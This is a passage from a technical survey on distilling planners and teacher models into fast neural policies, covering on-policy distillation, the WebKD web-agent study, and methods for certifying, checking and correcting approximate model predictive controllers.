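$$L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Vert\,\pi^\star(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

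where $y_{<t}$ is the student's text before token $t$. A simple estimate of each term uses only the token that the student wrote:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^\star(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the estimate is 2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher instead gives it 60%, the estimate is $-0.18$, and training makes it slightly more likely. The student thus learns which tokens went wrong, whereas from reinforcement learning with a single reward at the end it would learn only that the answer was wrong.

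The order of the two models inside the divergence also affects what the student learns. Cloning penalises the student for giving little probability to anything the teacher writes, so a small student has to spread its probability over every way the teacher might solve a problem. The loss above instead penalises writing what the teacher would not, so the student can learn one method well and leave out the others.

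Each query takes much less computation than running a planner. A transformer has to write text one token at a time, but it can score a finished text in a single pass. However, the student has to keep writing new answers as it changes.

A model can act as its own teacher if it has extra information. *Search-E1* (2026) alternates two kinds of training for a model that searches for information while it reasons. Reinforcement learning first rewards correct answers. The model then trains on its own new attempts, while the teacher version of the model sees one of its successful attempts at the same question as a guide. If the model solves a question in every attempt, the method drops that question from the next round. If it never solves the question, there is no guide, and only reinforcement learning can help. As in AlphaZero, the loop improves the model only where the teacher version does better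 than the student.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues found that on-policy distillation does not necessarily beat cloning when the student can copy its teacher closely. Its advantage over cloning should be larger when the teacher reasons for thousands of tokens and the student has to answer in a few hundred.

### Teaching web agents through text alone

On-policy distillation also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which the companies behind the strongest models often don't release. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (October 2026), Ishmam and Marino tested what a student can learn from a teacher's text when those probabilities are unavailable. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the students were three small open models that had to complete tasks on websites. At each step, the agent writes its reasoning, a plan and notes to itself, then an action such as a click.

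The method, WebKD, first trains the student to imitate the teacher's successful runs, then has it attempt the training tasks. For each failed run, the teacher finds the first mistake and rewrites the student's response at that step and every later one. As in data aggregation, each correction is for a page the student reached. The teacher also sees examples of the student's writing and imitates their style. The table gives success rates on the website version used in training, with standard errors of two to three percentage points for the trained students. GPT-5.5 itself succeeded in 70.9% of tasks.

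| Training | Qwen 3.5 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| Cloning, actions only | 9.7% | 12.3% | 19.4% |
| Cloning, full responses | 29.8% | 25.2% | 29.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 30.4% | 26.5% | 20.7% |
| Student corrects itself | 23.6% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Teacher takes over after the mistake | 25.6% | 25.0% | 34.3% |
| WebKD | 41.1% | 34.6% | 39.8% |

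Training on the student's own states was not enough. Reinforcement learning also uses those states, but it barely improved on cloning full responses for the two Qwen models and did much worse than cloning for Gemma. Students that corrected their own failures did worse than cloning for all three models, because they couldn't reliably tell which of their decisions were wrong.

The style of the corrections affected how much the student improved. When the teacher corrected the 4B student's responses in its own style, the student reached 33.0%, about three points above cloning and within the margin of error. Corrections in the student's style raised this to 41.1%. Ishmam and Marino attribute the difference to how unlikely the student was to produce the teacher's wording. Ordinary training is driven mostly by the tokens the student finds least likely. These were mainly in the reasoning, while the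 corrected action made up only a few percent of the loss. WebKD therefore also gives more weight to sentences that make the corrected action more likely, and discourages other changes to how the student reasons. With an ordinary loss on the same restyled corrections, the student reached 36.3%, so the data accounted for more of the gain than the new loss did.

On website versions the students had not seen in training, WebKD kept most of its advantage. On live websites, every method succeeded in less than 8% of tasks. The quality of the teacher mattered too. The 4B student reached 33.3% when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the corrections, but 26.9% when the much smaller Qwen-3.8 27B wrote them, which was no better than cloning alone.

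## Checking the policy and correcting it in use

The usual first test of a trained policy compares its actions with the planner's on recordings left out of training. This test can detect a network that has failed to learn, but it can't detect distribution shift, because the recordings contain only states the planner reached. It can also rank policies in the wrong order, as it did for the driving networks of Hoffmann and colleagues. Averaging the errors also hides rare mistakes. A steering error of 10 degrees in one state out of 100 adds only 0.1 degrees to the mean.

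### What to measure in rollouts

A rollout shows what the policy's errors lead to. The most basic measure is the share of rollouts that reach the goal in the allowed time. Another is the policy's cost relative to the planner's, with both controllers starting from the same states and meeting the same disturbances. This comparison can make the policy look better than it is if it includes only the rollouts that both controllers complete. If a policy crashes in ten drives out of 100 and its cost is 2% higher than the planner's in the other 90, leaving out the crashes makes it look almost as good as the planner. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in one of its measures by giving every failed rollout the largest possible cost difference.

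Constraint violations need a separate count because average cost can hide them, as it did in the cart experiment of Ghezzi and colleagues. The last measure is the longest time needed to compute one action on the processor that will run the policy, with every correction switched on.

### A planner that tolerates the policy's errors

In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) first choose how much error the policy may make, then design the planner to tolerate it. This specifies how accurate the policy has to be, which rollouts alone do not show.

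The engineer picks a bound $\eta$ and builds an MPC planner that respects all limits even if every action is off by up to $\eta$. Like other robust planners, it works with tighter limits than the real ones. The tightening grows along the plan, because an early error has more time to spread. At planned step $k$, the limits on the state shrink by the fraction

$$\epsilon_k=\epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,k}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}},$$

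where $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\eta$ and $\sqrt\rho$, which is below 1, describes how fast feedback can bring two nearby trajectories together (a form of incremental stability). With $\epsilon=0.02$ and $\sqrt\rho=0.8$, the limits shrink by 2% at the first step, 3.6% at the second and never more than 10%.

The engineer then trains a network on this planner's actions and runs the network from random starting states. A rollout passes if

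$$\lVert\hat\pi(s)-\pi^\star(s)\rVert_\infty\le\eta$$

in every state $s$ it visits, until the system reaches a region around the target where a simple controller is known to be safe. The norm takes the largest error in any component of the action. In a rollout that passes, the policy behaves like the planner with a disturbance that the planner can tolerate, so the real limits hold. A rollout that fails the test may still be harmless, so the share that passes is a lower bound on the share that is safe.

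The test counts whole rollouts because successive states depend on each other, so 100 steps of one drive are not 100 independent trials. It also needs a planner query at every step. A larger $\eta$ makes the network's task easier but tightens the planner's limits, which may leave the planner without a solution in some states. *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) applies the same approach to a robot arm, with a criterion that also allows for differences between the model and the arm.

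### How many runs are enough

Suppose an engineer wants 99% confidence that a policy succeeds in at least 99% of rollouts. If the true success rate were 99%, the chance of $n$ successes in a row would be $0.99^n$, which first falls below 1% at $n=459$. A lower success rate would make such a streak less likely, so 459 independent runs without a failure are enough. A test that allows one failure needs 662 runs.

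Hertneck and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any number of failures. If $\mu$ is the true success rate and $\tilde\mu$ is the rate observed in $n$ runs, its one-sided form is

$$\Pr\left[\tilde\mu-\mu\ge m\right]\le e^{-2nm^2}.$$

For a margin $m$ of one percentage point and 99% confidence, $n$ must be at least $\ln(100)/(2\times0.01^2)$, or 23,026 runs. The two-sided form that Hertneck and colleagues use needs 26,492. If 99.5% of the 23,026 runs succeed, the true rate is at least 98.5%. Every run would have to succeed to show a rate of 99%, and the direct calculation can show that with only a fiftieth as many runs. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many because it holds for any score between 0 and 1, such as a scaled cost difference, and doesn't take into account how little pass-or-fail results vary when nearly all are passes. An exact binomial bound is better for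 counting failures.

Both calculations apply only to the starting states and disturbances that the engineer sampled. A drone tested in calm air may still crash in wind. The policy may also fail in rare situations within the sample. If one start in 200 is close to a wall, a policy that crashes from every such start can still meet the 99% target.

The policy must also be final before the test begins. In Hertneck and colleagues' procedure, the engineer retrains a network that fails and tests it again. Each inadequate network has up to a 1% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes in 20 independent attempts can reach 18%. Each test therefore needs a stricter confidence level if testing is repeated.

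### The impact-wrench controller

*Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) uses this statistical test on a power tool that tightens bolts. A motor drives a hammer back against a spring, and the spring throws it against an anvil up to 40 times a second. The controller sets the motor's torque every millisecond. It has to make the hammer strike squarely and keep it from moving back more than 12 millimetres, because it would then hit the end of its groove and shake the tool.

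The planner took 115.9 milliseconds per action on average and 326 at worst. The network, trained on 1.5 million planner solutions, averaged 0.24 milliseconds, but its worst time of 1.64 milliseconds exceeded the one-millisecond deadline. These times come from a desktop processor, where other programs may have interrupted the calculation. On the test bench, a microcontroller ran the complete controller 1,000 times a second, but Benazet and colleagues report no worst-case time for it.

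In 97.99% of 35,000 simulated rollouts, the network's outputs never differed from the planner's by more than 2% of their full range. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true share is at least 97.12% with 99% confidence, just above the required 97%. An exact binomial bound would give about 97.8%. If each rollout covered one impact cycle of 27 milliseconds, the test required about 945,000 planner queries, or 30 hours of computing at the planner's average speed.

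However, the planner's limits were soft, meaning it could exceed them at a penalty, and Benazet and colleagues did not tighten them to allow for a 2% error. The test therefore shows how closely the network follows the planner but does not guarantee that the hammer stays within its limit. The direct evidence on violations comes from a simulation of 40 impacts, in which the planner and the network both stayed within the 12-millimetre limit and an ordinary speed controller repeatedly exceeded it. On the real tool, every controller stayed within the limit, even the speed controller, but the resistance was only moderate. The network also settled at a spring angle of about 0.16 radians at impact instead of the intended 0.2, probably because the model did not quite match the tool.

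### Certificates for every state in a region

A deterministic certificate bounds the policy's error in every state of a region, whereas a statistical test always leaves some share of the starting states uncovered. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) sets this bound before training, so the network needs no test afterwards. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) extends the method to planners whose actions can change abruptly between regions.

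The argument uses limits on steepness. Let $L^\star$ and $\hat L$ be the most that the planner's and the policy's actions change per unit of state, and let the policy be within $\varepsilon_D$ of the planner at every training state. At a distance $d$ from the nearest training state, the two actions differ by at most $\varepsilon_D+(L^\star+\hat L)d$. To keep the difference below the permitted error $\eta$, every state must have a training state within

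$$\delta=\frac{\eta-\varepsilon_D}{L^\star+\hat L}.$$

In a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables, $\delta=(0.05-0.01)/(3.15+3.5)\approx0.006$, and covering the region took 6.4 million planner solutions. At the planner's average of 20.7 milliseconds per solution, that is about 37 hours of computing. A drone moving only up and down, with two state variables, needed 1.2 million solutions. The number of solutions needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The reactor's data amount to about 50 points along each state variable. With six state variables, the same density would require about 16 billion solutions, or more than ten years on the same computer.

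The certificate is also very conservative. In 16,000 test states, the reactor policy's largest error was 0.0009, although the design allowed 0.05. For the drone, by the end of the 30-step plan, the planner could no longer use 31% of the permitted range of heights and 37% of the range of speeds.

The theorem is deterministic, but these examples rely on estimates. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the reactor planner's steepness from a sample of 10,000 states, which could have missed steeper places. Each state's nearest training state must also lie on the same side of any jump in the planner's actions, which dense coverage alone doesn't ensure.

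A certificate from November 2026 bounds the cost of the policy's plan instead of the error in its actions. Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, prove that the system settles near its target if every plan satisfies the limits and costs at most

$$c\,\lVert s-s_{\text{target}}\rVert^2+\beta$$

more than the best plan, for a small enough $c$. The smaller $\beta$ is, the closer the system gets. To bound the best plan's cost from below, they replace the dynamics with a simpler set of conditions that every real trajectory satisfies. They then split the region of starting states into smaller pieces until the bounds are tight enough.

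This certificate is only partly deterministic. The upper bound on the policy's own cost comes from 165 random samples in each piece, and with 99% confidence it holds for 95% of the states in that piece. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove stability, which requires a bound for every state. Their example, two connected water tanks, has only two state variables.

### Moving an action or plan back inside the limits

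A controller can also check each action before applying it. The simplest correction, projection, replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. In the system $s_{t+1}=1.2s_t+a_t$, suppose the action must stay between $-0.2$ and $0.2$. From any state between $-1$ and $1$, some permitted action keeps the system in that range, but once the state exceeds 1, no permitted action can stop it from growing. At $s=0.95$, a policy that outputs $-0.1$ would move the system to 1.04. Projection changes the action to $-0.14$, which moves the system to 1.

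This takes very little computation if the engineer knows the safe region. Such regions are hard to compute for general nonlinear systems, as Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*. A predictive safety filter avoids the problem by searching for a complete safe plan close to what the policy proposes. But this search is another optimisation at every step, with no firm limit on how long it takes.

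Wang and colleagues correct whole plans in rounds. In each round, they approximate the dynamics as linear around the current plan, starting with the network's, and find the smallest change that satisfies the limits. On the water tanks, at most ten rounds raised the share of plans within the limits from 38.56% to 99.92%, measured on the states used for training. The average time rose from 0.04 to 1.3 milliseconds, compared with 140 milliseconds for the planner. The procedure is certain to converge only if the network's plan is close enough to one within the limits.

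### Falling back on a stored plan

Hose and colleagues avoid optimisation in use altogether. Their network predicts a whole plan, and the controller always keeps a safe plan in reserve. Each step works as follows:

1. The network proposes a plan from the current state.
2. The controller simulates the plan and checks that it respects every limit and ends in a region where a simple controller is safe.
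3. If the plan passes and costs no more than the stored one, it replaces the stored plan.
4. The controller applies the first action of the stored plan, removes it, and adds one action from the simple controller at the end.

If the model is exact, the system moves to the state that the plan predicted, so the rest of the plan is still safe. The limits therefore hold no matter how bad the network is. The method needs a safe plan at the start, which may require one run of the planner. It also depends on the model being accurate, because an unexpected gust puts the system in a state for which the stored plan was never checked.

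Clement and colleagues measured how much the network contributes to such a controller. The table shows excess cost relative to the planner, which solved a new optimisation at every step. The planner also supplied the good first plan, while the poor one was safe but penalised effort far too heavily.

| System | Network plans accepted, good start | Excess cost, good start, stored plan only | Excess cost, good start, with network | Excess cost, poor start, stored plan only | Excess cost, poor start, with network |
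|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 99.1% | 1.59% | 0.10% | 11.2% | 0.85% |
| Chain of masses | 98.7% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 70.6% | 0.88% |
| Vehicle among obstacles | 98.3% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 18.0% | 0.10% |
| Robot arm | 97.2% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 71.3% | 5.3% |

The network was barely needed when the first plan was good, because the simulation had no disturbances. Following the stored plan to its end was almost as good as replanning, and for the arm it was slightly better than using the network. A poor first plan was a better test of the network, which then removed most of the excess cost. A decision took 0.32 to 0.46 milliseconds, compared with an average of 12 to 35 milliseconds for the planner. Without the check, the policies broke a limit in 0.6% to 7.0% of rollouts.

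The cost test in step 3 can be too strict. Near the target, both plans have costs close to zero, so the test can reject the network's plan over a negligible difference. For the robot arm, the strict test accepted only 4.4% of the network's plans. Clement and colleagues therefore let a new plan exceed the stored plan's cost by up to 90% of the previous step's cost, with a fixed cap. This raised acceptance to 97.1%. The predicted cost still falls at every step by at least a tenth of the previous step's cost, so the system converges to its target.

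### Using the network to start a short optimisation

The network's plan can also serve as the first guess for an optimiser. *PILOT* (Pulver, Eiras and colleagues, 2020) applies this to a two-stage planner for self-driving cars. The first stage solves a simplified problem to find a rough trajectory, and the second refines it with the full model of the car. The network replaces only the first stage.

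Pulver and colleagues trained the network by data aggregation, with the network and the second-stage optimiser driving together during data collection. On 1,000 simulated traffic problems, the average planning time fell from 0.87 to 0.12 seconds, and the average cost rose only from 0.57 to 0.58 on problems that both methods solved. The network alone often proposed motions a car cannot make, which the optimiser corrected.

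The drawback is that success and computing time again depend on an optimiser. It converged in 96.8% of problems when it started from the network's plan and in 99.2% when it started from the original first stage, so the car needs another safe action for when the optimiser fails. The benefit of using the network's plan also depends on the other starting points available. When the optimiser started from the assumption that the car continues at constant speed, it converged in 95.3% of problems, but the refinement took about a quarter of a second longer than from the network's plan. Hose and colleagues cite a study in which starting from a network's predictions increased the average computing time on nonlinear problems.

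### Stopping in unfamiliar states

A policy may also stop and hand over control when its training data no longer determine what to do. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a policy that moves to an environment with different dynamics. The learner has recordings of the teacher's states and actions from the old environment, but only its states from the new one.

The method, SeqRejectron, chooses a small set of other policies, called validators, that also fit the old recordings but disagree with the main policy in states where the data don't determine the right action. The main policy acts until any validator disagrees with it, then stops. For deterministic policies, the chance of stopping in the old environment shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $n$ is the number of recordings from each environment and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The extra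 cost before stopping in the new environment, as a share of the largest possible cost, shrinks at roughly the same rate. The guarantee doesn't depend separately on the horizon.

Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version with 30 labelled recordings per task. The gap in the table is the difference in return between the main policy and the teacher in the new environment. The teacher took over whenever the policy stopped.

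| Task and change | Share of the gap closed | Rollouts stopped in the old environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber, harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway, harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders, harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker, motors at 40% strength | 51% | 1.6% |

Choosing the validators carefully made a clear difference only for the pendulum. In the other four tasks, a random committee of networks and a simple disagreement threshold did about as well. Stopping does not help if the policy fails in states that look familiar. When a single shove at the start disturbed the walker, the method recovered nothing.

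When a policy copies a planner, the main difficulty is deciding what to do after the policy stops. The guarantee limits how often it stops in the old environment, but in a very different one it may stop in nearly every rollout. The tests also assume that the teacher can take over at any time without penalty. A planner that needs 100 milliseconds per action cannot take over a wrench that needs one every millisecond. The engineer has to provide either a simpler controller that is fast enough or a safe state to wait in, which is easier for a car that can pull over than for a drone that cannot simply stop its motors.

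### Training without the planner's answers

If the planner's model and objective are available, the network can learn from them directly. Clement and colleagues let a network propose a plan, simulate it with the model and adjust the weights to reduce

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{cost}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{limits}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{end}}+\lambda_4L_{\text{decrease}} .$$

The first term is the planner's own cost. The second and third penalise plans that break a limit or end outside the safe final region. The last penalises a new plan that fails to improve on the remainder of the previous plan, since the fallback controller would reject it. The $\lambda$ values set the weight of each term, and no term contains the planner's actions.

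The table compares this with imitation, without any correction in use. The recurrent network produces its plan one action at a time from the predicted states, while the ordinary network outputs the whole plan at once.

| System | Direct training, recurrent | Direct training, ordinary | Imitation, recurrent | Imitation, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 99.3% | 98.6% | 99.3% | 98.9% |
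| Chain of masses | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Vehicle among obstacles | 96.9% | 96.2% | 82.8% | 94.1% |
| Robot arm | 91.3% | 76.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The apparently decisive result for the arm mostly reflects the choice of training data. Every example started with the arm at rest, so the imitating networks' data never included the planner starting from a moving arm. Direct training also scored proposals from the state after the first action, when the arm was already moving. Data aggregation or noise injection would have given the imitating networks examples that start from a moving arm, but the comparison included neither. The methods performed almost equally on the quadcopter and the chain.

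Direct training did not save planner time in this comparison either, because Clement and colleagues ran the planner on all 130,000 sampled starting states to discard those without a solution. At the planner's average speed, that takes 26 to 76 minutes per system. Direct training saves much more planner time when each solution takes seconds or when imitation needs millions of solutions.

Direct training can also be hard to get working. Pulver and colleagues tried an earlier version of it on their driving problems, and it failed on the full set. On a simpler set, with at most three parked vehicles on a straight road, they had to introduce the constraints one at a time and tune their weights. The resulting network still broke limits on motion, collisions and comfort. PILOT met these limits in the 99.4% of problems where its optimiser converged, but unlike that network, it could correct its plans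 in use.

Direct training is better when planner queries are slow, the model is differentiable and penalties can express the limits well. Like the loss of Milios and colleagues, it also handles cases where two routes round an obstacle are equally good. Copying the planner is better when the planner is a tree search, when the simulator provides no usable gradients, or when good plans are hard to reach by small improvements. The planner can then take minutes to find a good plan that gradient descent would miss, and the network only has to learn the result.
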